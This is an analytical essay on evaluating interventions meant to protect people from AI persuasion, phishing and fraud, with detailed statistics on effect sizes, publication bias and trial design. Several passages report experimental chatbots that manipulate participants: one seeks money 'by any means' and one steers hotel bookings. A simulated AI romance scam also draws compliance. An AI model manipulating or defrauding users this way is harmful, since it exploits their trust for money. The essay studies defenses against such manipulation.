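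The team randomly assigned American adults to LLMimic or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked with one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children. Another tried to get money by any means and for no particular cause, a task taken from OpenAI's tests of manipulative behavior in its models. The third helped people book a hotel in New York while promoting certain hotels as "Featured". The team analyzed the 274 participants who finished and passed attention checks, and counted them as persuaded if they gave any money or chose the target hotel. The intervals in the table are approximate and were calculated from the paper's counts.

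| Chatbot | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after LLMimic | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | 41 of 54 (75.9%) | 36 of 52 (69.2%) | −6.7 (−24 to 10) |
| Malicious request for money | 11 of 34 (32.4%) | 11 of 42 (26.2%) | −6.2 (−27 to 14) |
| Hotel | 27 of 45 (60.0%) | 21 of 47 (44.7%) | −15.3 (−36 to 5) |
| All | 79 of 133 (59.4%) | 68 of 141 (48.2%) | −11.2 (−23 to 1) |

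Fan and colleagues report that the tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded (the number of people persuaded divided by the number not persuaded) by 42% (p = .045). The share of people persuaded fell by less, from 59% (79 of 133) after the video to 48% (68 of 141) after the tutorial. That is a drop of 11 percentage points, or about a fifth.

The result is also fragile. The 42% reduction comes from a model that adjusts for education, experience with AI, the type of chatbot and other characteristics, and its interval runs from a 1% reduction to a 66% reduction. Adjusting is legitimate, but the unadjusted comparison in the table's last row just misses significance, as does the total effect in another of the paper's models (p = .053). Results this close to the significance threshold tend to exaggerate the true effect.

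It is unclear whether literacy contributed to the effect. Participants rated their own literacy, and the tutorial group scored 55.2 out of 70, compared with 51.4 for the video group. The biggest gains were in people's confidence that they could explain how AI is trained and choose tools to program one, skills that a 15-minute game is very unlikely to have taught them. Their ratings of how well they could notice or prevent AI's influence on them barely changed. People with higher literacy scores were no harder to persuade. If the effect is real, the examples of manipulation may have worked as a warning, much like Orchinik and Rand's notice.

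The outcome measure is the weakest part of the design. The chatbot approached people soon after the lesson, so the trial does not show whether the effect lasts. Participants also knew they would not lose real money. Most importantly, the trial counted a gift to a real charity as being persuaded, just like a payment to a swindler, so someone who refused everybody would have had a perfect score. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to build general resistance that does not distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion.

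The paper reports some signs of better judgment, though. Among people who paid, those who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity ($72, against $63 after the video) and less to the malicious chatbot ($43, against $61). Averaged over everyone, including those who paid nothing, the charity got about $50 per person after the tutorial and $47 after the video, and the malicious chatbot got $11 and $20. A lesson that taught people to tell the two apart would produce this pattern. But only 11 people in each group paid the malicious chatbot, and the $8 gap has an interval from roughly −$5 to $22.

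The paper also reports that the tutorial group found the hotel chatbot more truthful and socially responsible. The "truthful" rating came from a question about whether people had enough information to decide. The "socially responsible" rating came from a question about their attitude to AI persuasion in general, and a more favorable attitude is a questionable goal for a lesson meant to protect people from such persuasion.

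### Phishing training at work

Phishing emails imitate a trusted sender to make people click a link or reveal a password. For years, employers have trained staff to resist them and tested the training by sending simulated attacks among real emails. These trials are the closest field evidence on AI literacy as a defense against fraud, because the targets are busy and do not know which message is the test.

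*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical center. Each employee got one simulated phishing email a month over eight months in 2023. Those who clicked the link saw a training page, except for a randomly chosen control group, who saw only an error page. The training was either static or interactive, and either generic or about the email they had just fallen for.

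Across the trial's ten emails, an average of 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the training groups. The 1.7-point difference (before rounding) was statistically significant but of little practical use, since an attacker may need only one click. If 20 people receive an email and decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 95% at the control group's rate and 92% at the training groups' rate.

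The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. About 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, and 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. A company that sent the vacation email before a course and the password email after it would see clicks fall sharply even if the course had taught nothing. Vendors' before-and-after charts therefore can't show whether training worked without a control group that gets the same emails.

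One reason for the small effect is that few people learned anything. Only those who clicked saw a lesson, over half the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of sessions. The 1.7 points are therefore the effect of running the program, and reading the lesson carefully might do more. People who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of later clicking than people who were sent one but didn't finish it. Ho and colleagues doubt that this only reflects who chose to finish, because completing a static lesson brought no such benefit. That is some evidence for a real effect, but finishing the interactive lesson required answering every question, which may select for more careful people than clicking a button at the bottom of a static page does.

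The medical center also required annual security training, with videos and quizzes on phishing. Employees who had just taken it clicked on phishing links about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier. The timing was not randomized, so this evidence is weaker than the main trial, but it suggests that compulsory courses may do little to help.

Earlier trials, as Ho and colleagues describe them, are no more encouraging. Lain and colleagues followed 14,000 employees of another organization for 15 months and found that trained employees clicked more often than untrained ones. In a later, smaller study, training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning of consequences for the next failure. Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference over three rounds. Favorable results came mostly from laboratories, where volunteers gave the lesson their full attention, or from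 workplaces with no proper control group.

Clicks are also an incomplete measure. The hospital's data did not include how many people reported the emails, although a quick report can let the security team warn everyone else. The trial also did not test how employees responded to genuine emails, so an employee who stopped opening links from the personnel department would count as a success even if she missed the enrollment deadline for her health insurance as a result.

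### Fraud education for consumers

Members of the public have no security team to protect them, and the outcome they care about is whether they lose money. In *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* (2014), Susanne Scheibe and colleagues warned past victims of telemarketing fraud about a particular scam. Two or four weeks later, a former telemarketer phoned them with a mock scam, either the one in the warning or a different one. People were less likely to accept outright whichever scam they had been warned about. Those warned about the same scam refused more firmly, while those warned about a different one were more often just skeptical.

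This is a better test than a quiz, because the call came weeks later and participants had to recognize the danger on their own. Jeremy Burke and colleagues (2022) found that short online lessons could reduce people's interest in fraudulent investments, but they measured interest with a survey and did not track actual losses. Neither trial shows how much money education saves. A bank could measure this by offering a lesson to randomly chosen customers and using its own records to compare their losses with those of other customers. If 2% of customers lose money to fraud in a year and the lesson prevents a quarter of those losses, the trial would need about 11,000 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

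AI adds to the threat of fraud, but teaching people to recognize AI may not protect them. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) compared human and AI chat partners in a simulated romance scam, in which a swindler builds a relationship before making a request. Participants trusted the AI partners more and complied with their requests 46% of the time, significantly more often than with the humans' requests. When later told that one partner had been an AI, 20 of 22 participants correctly identified it, but they had already responded to the requests. Human swindlers can run the same scheme, so it is safer to teach people how to handle the request itself, such as by never sending money to someone they have met only online.

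### Refusing the right requests

Ideally, a lesson of this kind produces selective resistance, meaning that people refuse manipulative requests more often but keep accepting sound ones. Testing for this requires four groups. Half the participants get the lesson and half do not, and within each half some face a manipulative request and others a sound one.

LLMimic's charity and malicious chatbots come close to this design. The tutorial raised refusals of the malicious request by 6.2 percentage points and refusals of the charity by 6.7, so it made people no more selective. If we count refusing the charity as a false alarm, d′ (the measure of discrimination used earlier for images) was 1.16 after the video and 1.14 after the tutorial. But the two scenarios had only 182 participants in total, and the half-point difference between the two increases has an interval of about 27 points either way.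 A trial would need around 650 people in each of the four groups to detect a 10-point difference reliably.

Political persuasion is a poor subject for such a test. Orchinik and Rand point out that the issues they used have reasonable arguments on both sides, so the notice may have protected some people from manipulation and made others ignore a good argument. Questions with known answers would be better. Bengio and colleagues list an experiment in which 1,242 people answered trivia questions with financial incentives while an AI tried to influence them. If the AI argued for the right answer half the time, a good lesson would make people follow it less when it was wrong and just as much when it was right.

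Learning to recognize a manipulative tactic is not enough to help people tell true from false. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 7,286 participants in which inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people identify it, but made them better at telling true from false only when the lesson included a reminder to think about accuracy. That evidence comes mostly from static posts and headlines, and a chatbot that mixes useful answers with manipulative ones may be harder to judge.

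As with false alarms about images, how much general refusal is acceptable depends on the harm it does. A program against phone fraud can tolerate some loss of trust, because people can call back. The same loss would be a serious problem for a general course on AI, because someone who rejects whatever a chatbot tells him may also reject a correct warning about his medication.

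## How large an effect is and how large it must be

Even when a trial measures the right outcome, a buyer may not know how to interpret the size of the effect. Suppose a vendor reports that a course improved people's resistance to scams by 0.30 standard deviations (d = 0.30). The buyer has to work out whether that is a large effect, how much of it would remain in a better study, and whether an effect of that size is worth the price.

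### Why Cohen's labels mislead

Researchers mostly describe effect sizes with labels that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in the 1960s, under which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, Kraft (2020) explains that Cohen based them on a handful of tightly controlled laboratory experiments, mostly on undergraduates, and recommended them only when no better basis was available.

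Kraft offers a better basis for schools. He collected 1,942 effects on standardized tests from 747 randomized trials of education programs, and the median was 0.10. He proposes calling effects below 0.05 small, 0.05 to 0.20 medium, and 0.20 or more large, which divides them roughly into thirds. About seven in ten are below Cohen's threshold for "small". Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, adds that publication bias surely hides many more failures.

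An effect of 0.20 standard deviations can be called large because it is more than a year of schooling contributes in the later grades. By fifth grade, students improve by only about 0.40 standard deviations a year, and schools account for around 40% of that, or roughly 0.16, at a cost of more than $10,000 per student.

Effects are even smaller in large trials. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019), in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, reviewed 141 of them in the UK and the US, with 1.2 million students, and found an average effect of 0.06. The average confidence interval was 0.30 wide, so a typical one would run from about −0.09 to 0.21, or from mild harm to a large benefit by Kraft's standard. Sims (2020), in *Informing Better Trial Design*, accepts that 40% of these trials were uninformative about impact, but argues that bigger trials are an affordable way to fix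 this.

None of these benchmarks transfers directly to AI literacy. Scores on a test of spotting fake images, given minutes after a lesson on them, should rise far more than year-end math scores, so an effect of 0.20 would be unimpressive there. Hill, Bloom and colleagues (2008) argue in *Empirical Benchmarks for Interpreting Effect Sizes in Research* that no universal rule exists and that an effect should be compared with those of similar programs, people and measures. Few such comparisons are available yet for AI literacy. The school figures are still useful for checking optimistic claims. If a short course were reported to have an effect of 0.8 on something as hard to change as fraud losses, that effect would be larger than at least nine in ten of those Kraft collected.

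The size of d also depends on how much the scores vary. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026), a statistics blog post, describes a cafeteria experiment in which larger portions increased how much of the main dish people ate by d = 3.08. Many diners finished their plates, so the amounts eaten clustered at the maximum and the standard deviation was tiny. The effect on calories for the whole meal was about d = 0.80. A quiz so easy that most people get full marks could inflate d in the same way, which is a good reason to ask for the raw difference as well.

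### A tenth of a grade point

In the National Study of Learning Mindsets, the intervention raised lower achievers' grades by an average of 0.10 points on a four-point scale, or d = 0.11. For an individual student, that is close to nothing. It is equivalent to raising the grade in one of four core subjects by 0.4 points, roughly from a B to a B+, and leaving the other three unchanged. An effect of this size would move a student in the middle of the class from the 50th percentile to the 54th.

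A school system might see it differently, because the lesson takes less than an hour and cut the share of lower achievers with mostly D's and F's by five percentage points. If a million such students took it and the effect held, 50,000 fewer would end the year with those grades. Kraft considers even an effect of 0.10 "large and impressive" when it comes from a large, preregistered field experiment with a broad measure of achievement.

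Both calculations are right, and a funder should care more about the second. But multiplying by a million also multiplies any error. A bias of 0.05 hardly matters if the true effect is 0.50, whereas it could account for half of a mindset-sized effect or all of the 0.05 that the critics found on average. A smaller claimed effect therefore needs a better study behind it. Even an inexpensive lesson takes class time, and fifty minutes each for a million students is more than 800,000 hours.

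### What makes published effects too large

Small studies report much larger effects than large ones. In Kraft's collection, the median effect was 0.24 in studies with up to 100 students and 0.03 in those with more than 2,000. Some of this gap may be real, because researchers can afford to test intensive programs only on small groups. Publication bias probably also explains part of it, because it inflates the reported effects of small studies the most.

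The choice of test matters about as much. Kraft reports that effects on tests written by the researchers, or closely matched to the lesson, are often two to four times as large as effects on broad state tests. In the 1980s, students of the psychologist Benjamin Bloom found that a few weeks of tutoring raised scores on tests of probability or map-making by 2.0 standard deviations. Recent trials of much more intensive tutoring used ordinary math tests and found effects between a twentieth and an eighth as large.

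Inoculation lessons may have the same problem. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) note substantial evidence that these lessons help people recognize manipulation techniques when a researcher asks them to. As the title indicates, the lessons helped much less when people encountered the techniques in a feed.

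Most tests come immediately after the lesson, when memory is at its best, which also makes the lesson look more effective. Flexibility in the analysis has the same effect. A team that can choose between two outcomes, adjust for background or not, and keep or drop inattentive participants has eight possible results. If the eight were independent, a useless lesson would have a 34% chance of producing at least one significant result. They overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%. In 49 trials funded by the US Department of Education, which requires researchers to preregister their designs and report their findings, the median effect was 0.03.

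Developers who evaluate their own lesson often write the test, choose the analysis and decide whether to publish, so one conflict of interest can inflate the reported effect in several ways. Because these sources of inflation overlap, a buyer who applies a separate discount for each and multiplies them together would get too low an estimate.

### Nudges in journals and in government

Research on nudges shows most clearly how much published effects can shrink. A nudge is a small change in how an organization presents a choice, without banning any option or changing the financial incentives much. One example is a letter encouraging members of the armed forces to rejoin a retirement savings plan. Like literacy lessons, nudges are cheap and easy to deliver to everyone. More than 200 teams around the world, many of them called nudge units, design them for governments.

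DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the results of every trial that two of the largest American nudge units had run, published or not. They analyzed 126 trials covering 23 million people. The average nudge raised by 1.4 percentage points the share of people who did what the letter or message asked. In comparable trials published in academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points.

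The median sample was 484 people per nudge in the journals and 10,006 in the nudge units, according to DellaVigna and Linos (2020), the working-paper version of the study. The typical journal trial could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. Trials without a significant result were also only about a tenth as likely to be written up and published as trials with one. The working paper concluded that publication bias could explain the whole gap in effect size, but the published version attributes about 70% of it to selective publication made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For example, the journal trials used more face-to-face contact, while government teams relied on letters and email.

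Knowing the published research did not help people predict the results of the government trials. Their median forecast was 4 points, nearly three times the actual effect. Nudge practitioners came much closer, forecasting 1.95 points. A funder who asks academics what to expect from a literacy program may get a similar overestimate.

A gain of 1.4 points from a nudge is still worth having if sending one more letter costs almost nothing. The estimate is also precise enough to plan around.

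A dispute over the average effect of nudges followed in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Stephanie Mertens and three colleagues had combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average of d = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, using a method that averages over several models of publication bias, and got 0.04. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, they got 0.11 and weak evidence of a real effect, which their title does not reflect. The estimate for nudges that give people information, probably the closest relatives of an AI literacy notice, fell from 0.25 to zero.

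Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. Their team included David Yeager and Elizabeth Tipton, who had defended growth mindset lessons, and they emphasized how much effects vary, as Tipton had in that dispute. They wrote that even if publication bias was severe, most individual effects would be spread across a full standard deviation on either side of the average, although the bias may have produced much of that spread. They wanted researchers to find out when and where nudges work.

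In September 2026, Replication Index objected to both corrections because they assume that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. Centering that curve near zero implies that nearly half of all nudges backfire. Because about 91% of the published effects are positive, it also implies that most of the negative results went unpublished. But most nudges might do very little while a few do a lot and almost none backfire. The published data can't show which explanation is right. Replication Index therefore recommends averaging only the positive true effects, which gives 0.26 or 0.44 depending on the model.

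The objection to the symmetry assumption is a good one, and an average near zero does not show that every nudge fails. The proposed replacement is much less useful to a buyer, because any bell curve centered on zero has a positive half with a positive average, even if as many nudges do harm as good. The buyer does not know in advance which half a new program belongs to. Later evidence has not supported the high averages either. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reached their negative conclusion after a similar correction.

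### Averages for media literacy and inoculation

Media literacy lessons teach people to judge news, advertising and other media, and researchers have tested them for much longer than AI literacy programs. In 2012, Se-Hoon Jeong, Hyunyi Cho and Yoori Hwang averaged the results of 51 interventions and found an effect size of 0.37 on outcomes ranging from knowledge of the media to behavior. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 49 experiments on misinformation, with 81,155 participants, Guanxiong Huang and colleagues found an overall effect size of 0.60. The effect was 0.27 on belief in misinformation and 1.04 on sharing it.

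The figure for sharing is hard to believe, because it would mean that the average person who took a lesson was less inclined to share misinformation than 85% of people who took none. By contrast, the preregistered experiment with five deepfake lessons found no significant effect on sharing.

*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 inoculation studies with 42,530 participants. It corrected for publication bias using trim-and-fill, which looks for a lopsided spread of results and adds the hypothetical missing studies that would balance it.

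| Outcome | Average effect (d) | After correction for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Less belief in misinformation | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| More belief in true information | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Telling the two apart | 0.20 | 0.20 (no missing studies found) |

The last row matters most for a safety claim. It looks the strongest, but it is based on only 12 studies. For health misinformation alone, the two available studies show an average effect of 0.06, which is not statistically significant. Most of the 42 studies tested people immediately after the intervention.

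The whole analysis is also in some doubt, so all three averages are provisional until someone redoes it. Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) checked it against the original studies in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*. They say that at least 11 of the 31 studies behind the figure for belief in misinformation should not have counted, and that Lu's team made implausible guesses at the sample sizes in three studies. They also found two more studies that belonged in the last row. Two weeks before that letter appeared, Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had clarified their methods in *Correction* but announced no new averages. They confirmed that they had counted scales mixing true and false items as measures of belief in misinformation.

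*A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), the reanalysis mentioned earlier, supports the claim that inoculation improves discrimination. It covers 33 experiments and 37,025 people, with open data and a preregistered plan. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, admires the method but points out that all the experiments come from the research group that champions inoculation. If they share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to recognize, averaging will not remove it. Stafford still became more inclined to think that inoculation works, which seems reasonable. There is no clear sign that the developers report larger effects than other teams. In Lu and colleagues' data, the developers' studies had a smaller effect on belief in misinformation (0.29, against 0.41 for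 everyone else), but the difference was not significant.

For two of these cases, we can estimate roughly how much of the effect remains after correction. If selective publication explains 70% of the gap between journals and nudge units, removing it lowers the journal average from 8.7 points to about 3.6, or 41% of the original. For inoculation, the effect on belief in misinformation falls from 0.36 to 0.14, or 39% of the original. So a buyer without better evidence could multiply a small, unregistered study's published effect by 0.4. The vendor's 0.30 would become 0.12, before any further reduction because the vendor wrote the test. The nudge meta-analysis suggests that even 0.4 may be too high. A large preregistered trial that the researchers had committed to publishing needs little or no discount of this kind.

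### How LLMimic could overstate its effect

The same reasoning works for a single trial. Fan and colleagues estimated that LLMimic, their tutorial on how language models learn, cut the odds of being persuaded by 42%. On the log-odds scale, the estimate is −0.54 with a standard error of 0.27.

To be significant at the usual 5% level, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which in this trial is 0.53. The trial found an effect of 0.54, but any significant estimate would have had to be about that large or larger, whatever the true effect was.

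Suppose the true effect is half the estimate, −0.27, which is one standard error from zero. If many teams ran the same trial, their estimates would scatter around −0.27 in a bell curve, and only about 17% would be statistically significant. The average size of those significant estimates would be 0.67, or 2.5 times the true effect. Readers who saw only the significant trials would think the tutorial cut the odds of persuasion by about half, when it cut them by about a quarter.

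| True effect (log odds) | True cut in the odds | Chance of a significant result | Average overstatement when significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.54 | 42% | 52% | 1.4 times |
| −0.27 | 24% | 17% | 2.5 times |
| −0.135 | 13% | 8% | 4.8 times |

Even if the estimate is exactly right, a repeat of the trial with the same sample size would have only about a 50% chance of reaching statistical significance. A failed replication would therefore be weak evidence that the tutorial doesn't work.

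The calculation assumes that the true effect is half the estimate, which is a mild assumption given what happened to nudges and inoculation. A trial with a good chance of detecting the smaller effect would need about 2,150 participants, about eight times the 274 that Fan and colleagues analyzed.

### How many people a trial needs

There is a simple rule for planning a trial or checking someone else's:

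n per group ≈ 16 / d²

A study comparing two groups needs about 16/d² people in each group for an 80% chance of a significant result, where d is the true effect. For that, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero, and the standard error of d with n people in each group is about √(2/n). Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives 15.7/d², which rounds to 16/d².

| True effect (d) | People per group |
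|---|---|
| 0.37 (the older media literacy average) | about 120 |
| 0.20 | 400 |
| 0.14 (inoculation and belief in misinformation, corrected) | about 800 |
| 0.10 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people a study needs to detect it. If a team plans for an effect of 0.37 and recruits 120 people per group, but the true effect is 0.14, it has only about a one in five chance of a significant result. If it does get one, the published effect will be much too large.

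The rule assumes that the trial randomly assigns individual students. If it assigns whole classes of 25 instead, and a tenth of the variation in scores lies between classes, it needs 3.4 times as many students. The rule also assumes that the outcome is a score on a scale, and it gives sample sizes that are far too small for rare events.

### The smallest effect worth paying for

Statistical significance is no guide to whether a program is worth its cost. For that, a funder should decide before seeing any results how small an effect would still justify the money. Where the harm is financial, this takes one division:

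smallest worthwhile reduction in losses = cost per person / expected loss per person

Suppose that 2% of a bank's customers lose money to fraud each year and the average victim loses $2,000. The expected loss is $40 per customer. An online lesson costs the bank $2 per customer and takes 15 minutes of the customer's time, worth another $5 at $20 an hour. The full cost is $7, so the lesson has to prevent 17.5% of a year's losses to break even. These figures are invented, and a bank would substitute its own.

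Small changes in the assumptions move the threshold a lot. If the bank ignores its customers' time, the lesson needs to prevent only 5% of losses. If the protection lasts six months instead of a year, both thresholds double. If the lesson makes customers hang up on the bank's real fraud department often enough to cost $2 each, the cost rises from $7 to $9 and the lesson has to prevent 22.5% of losses. A public funder should count only fraud that the lesson stops altogether, not cases where the fraudster moves on to someone else.

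If a lesson prevented 17.5% of losses by reducing the number of victims, the fraud rate would fall from 2% to 1.65%. That is an effect size of about 0.11, almost exactly the effect of the mindset lesson on lower achievers. A lesson with that effect would pay for itself, even though the effect is below what Cohen labels "small".

Such an effect would be difficult to prove because so few customers lose money in any year. A trial would need about 23,000 people in each group to detect a fall from 2% to 1.65% in the share who do, and about 300,000 in each group to detect a relative reduction of 5%. So a very cheap lesson can be worth giving even if its effect is too small for most organizations to measure. A national bank could run a trial that size, but a library would have to rely on trials elsewhere or measure a more immediate outcome, such as responses to simulated scam calls.

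When nobody can put a price on the harm, as with political manipulation, a funder can compare programs by effect per dollar. Kraft compares two school programs this way. Intensive tutoring raised math scores by 0.23 at more than $2,500 per student, while free breakfast for all students raised them by 0.09 at $50 to $200. Although its effect was smaller, breakfast raised scores at least about five times as much per dollar.

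The learner's time can be most of a course's cost. Canada's three-hour course costs the government about $12 per person, but three hours of the learner's time at $20 an hour add $60. Preventing all of the $40 expected fraud loss for a year would not cover the $72 total. However, the course has several other aims, so fraud prevention should not have to cover the full cost. If half an hour dealt with fraud, a fair share of the cost would be $12, and that half hour would need to prevent 30% of a year's losses. By comparison, the hospital phishing training described earlier reduced clicks by about 12%.

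## For whom and where a program works

The 17.5% reduction in fraud losses that a bank's lesson needs to break even is an average over all customers. One lesson might reduce everyone's losses by 17.5%. Another might reduce losses by 45% among customers under 60 but increase losses by 10% among older ones, perhaps by making them overconfident. If the two age groups initially lose equal amounts, both lessons have the same average effect, but the bank should not send the second one to its older customers.

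### Prediction intervals

A confidence interval shows how precisely researchers have measured an average effect, while a prediction interval shows the range of true effects to expect at a new site, such as the next library to run a program.

Suppose researchers test a lesson at 50 sites and find an average effect of 0.10, with a standard error of 0.02. The true effects at the sites vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.10. If they follow a bell curve, the two 95% intervals are:

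Confidence interval = 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.02 = 0.06 to 0.14

Prediction interval = 0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10² + 0.02²) = −0.10 to 0.30

The lesson clearly works on average. But a library that adopts it could get three times the average benefit or do slight harm, and at about one site in six the true effect is below zero. Testing 500 sites would narrow the confidence interval to about 0.09 to 0.11 but would hardly change the prediction interval, because the effect would still vary just as much from site to site.

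The raw results from each site exaggerate this variation. With 200 people in each group, a site's estimate has a standard error of 0.10. Even if the true effect were 0.10 at every site, chance alone would spread the estimates from about −0.10 to 0.30, and the program would seem to work at some sites and fail at others. To find the real variation, researchers subtract the part that chance explains. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.14, the true effects have a standard deviation of √(0.14² − 0.10²), or about 0.10.

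### Two views of heterogeneity

Christopher Bryan, Elizabeth Tipton and David Yeager called for a "heterogeneity revolution" in behavioral science in 2021. They argued that most effects vary, so researchers who test an intervention on whatever sample is convenient should expect conflicting results. A lesson that succeeds with people it happens to suit may then fail elsewhere, even if nobody made a mistake. They wanted researchers to deliberately sample varied sites and measure the characteristics that should matter according to theory.

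The main example was the National Study of Learning Mindsets. Its first report focused on lower-achieving students, and a second found that the lesson raised grades only when students' math teachers had more of a growth mindset themselves. If that result holds up, a principal might start with the teachers.

The objection, familiar from the mindset dispute, is that supporters can defend any failed claim by saying that the effect varies across people and settings. If they can always find another moderator after a trial fails, no result counts against the lesson.

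Brooke Macnamara, a critic of mindset lessons, co-wrote *Individual Responses versus Aggregate Group-Level Results* (2023), which reanalyzes three papers to examine how effects varied among individual students. In one experiment, about 300 ninth-graders took either a mindset lesson on how personality can change or a control lesson, and the original researchers reported an effect on grades of about 0.28. The reanalysis paired every student who took the mindset lesson with every control student, and the mindset student had the higher grade in only about half the pairs. The paper concludes that either the lesson did little and the variation was mostly random, or it lowered nearly as many students' grades as it raised.

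Comparing pairs of students can't show whether a lesson harmed anyone. If a lesson raised every student's grades by 0.28 standard deviations, a student who took it would get a higher grade than one who didn't in about 58% of pairs and a lower grade in the other 42%, even though the lesson harmed nobody. With an effect of 0.10, the student who took it would get the higher grade in 53% of pairs. A figure near 50% is therefore consistent with either a small benefit for everyone or a mixture of benefit and harm. To count the students harmed, researchers would need to know how each student would have done without the lesson.

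The reanalysis shows that a small effect changes any one student's prospects very little. It also shows that claims about variation are hard for outsiders to check, because only two of the 63 studies in Macnamara and Burgoyne's meta-analysis had posted data on individual students.

### How to recognize a real moderator

Each side is right about some studies, depending largely on how they are designed. Before seeing the results, researchers should name the moderator and predict which group will benefit more, because the best of several groups can look good by chance alone.

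A claim that a program works better for one group than another requires a test of the difference between the groups. Suppose a lesson improves women's scores by 0.20 and men's by 0.10, each with a standard error of 0.09. The difference between them is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.13, which is no evidence that women and men responded differently. But a vendor might still announce that the lesson works only for women, because the result is statistically significant for women and not for men.

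Detecting such differences takes very large trials. A trial needs about 800 people to detect an overall effect of 0.20, but 3,200 to detect a difference of 0.20 between the effects in two equal-sized groups, and nearly 13,000 to detect a difference of 0.10. When the moderator is a characteristic of the site, such as a school's funding, the number of sites matters too. The correlation between the moderator and the effect has to exceed 0.63 to be significant with ten sites, and 0.24 with 65 sites, the number in the National Study.

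The sites must also differ on the moderator. A trial in twelve suburban libraries can't show whether a workshop helps people in poor rural districts, however many people attend. Finally, the same pattern should appear in a second trial. Researchers who have no prediction can search half of their data for a promising group and check the result in the other half, but this is weaker evidence than a new trial because both halves come from the same places and use the same test.

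The National Study meets these standards fairly well. It tested predicted moderators in varied schools, but its evidence on peer norms was weak and still needs replication.

### Facebook's tips in the United States and India

In April 2017, Facebook promoted its "Tips to Spot False News" at the top of users' feeds in 14 countries. The best evidence on how the tips work in different places comes from *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess, Lerner and colleagues, 2020), which reports preregistered experiments around national elections in the United States and India. In the treatment groups, Americans read Facebook's ten tips, such as "be skeptical of headlines", and Indians read six adapted tips.

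People rated real and false headlines from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). Discernment is the gap between a person's average ratings of mainstream and false headlines.

| | United States, online | India, online | India, face to face |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the first survey | 4,907 | 3,273 | 3,744 |
| College graduates | 32% | 76% | 6% |
| Change in ratings of false headlines | −0.20 | −0.13 | None detected |
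| Change in ratings of mainstream headlines | −0.05 | −0.07 | None detected |
| Change in discernment | +0.15 | +0.06 | None detected |
| Change in discernment in a second survey, weeks later | +0.05 | None detected | None detected |

In the United States, discernment improved by 26.5% relative to the control group, and about a third of the gain remained at the second survey, typically 20 days later. In the Indian online sample, it improved by about 17%, but the gain did not last.

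Later papers sometimes leave out that exception. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News*, for example, says that such tips work in the United States and many other countries, and that the improvements "appear to endure for several weeks". An official in Delhi would reasonably take that to include India. The American test was also easier, because its second survey reused headlines from the first, while the Indian surveys used new ones. The difference in how long the gain lasted may therefore come from the headlines rather than the people.

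The initial gain may have been smaller in India because fewer people there understood the tips. About 66% of the Americans who got the tips answered questions about them correctly afterwards, compared with 28% of the Indian online group. Guess and colleagues estimated that the tips raised discernment by 0.22 in both countries among people who understood them. This estimate assumes that the tips had no effect on anyone who failed the questions. If that is roughly right, clearer tips might have worked as well in India as in the United States.

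The face-to-face sample came from a largely rural part of Uttar Pradesh, where interviewers read the survey aloud. Only 11% of these people used WhatsApp, compared with 90% of the Indian online sample, and they were older and had much less schooling. The trial can't show which of these differences mattered. It also didn't establish that the tips improved discernment less in this group than online, because the interval for the difference (−0.13 to 0.02) includes zero. However, the difference for false headlines alone was significant.

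India has also changed since those 2019 surveys. It had about 1.09 billion internet users by March 2026, according to *Social Media Literacy and Health Information-Seeking Behavior Among School Students and Educators*. A rural sample today would probably include far more people used to judging messages on a phone.

### Two trials in Bihar

In Bihar, India's poorest state, Sumitra Badrinathan tried something more intensive than tips. In *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (2021), 1,224 adults received a home visit during the 2019 general election. For up to an hour, an interviewer showed people how to trace a photo's origin and use a fact-checking site, and corrected four false political stories (Badrinathan 2020, the working-paper version). The control group learned about plastic pollution instead.

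Two weeks later, the lesson had made no significant difference to how many false stories people identified. But Badrinathan had predicted that the effect would depend on whether people supported the governing party, the BJP, and had randomly assigned supporters and non-supporters separately. Among six false stories that favored the BJP, the lesson led non-supporters to identify 0.28 more and supporters 0.14 fewer. In a sample with two supporters for every non-supporter, these effects would average about zero.

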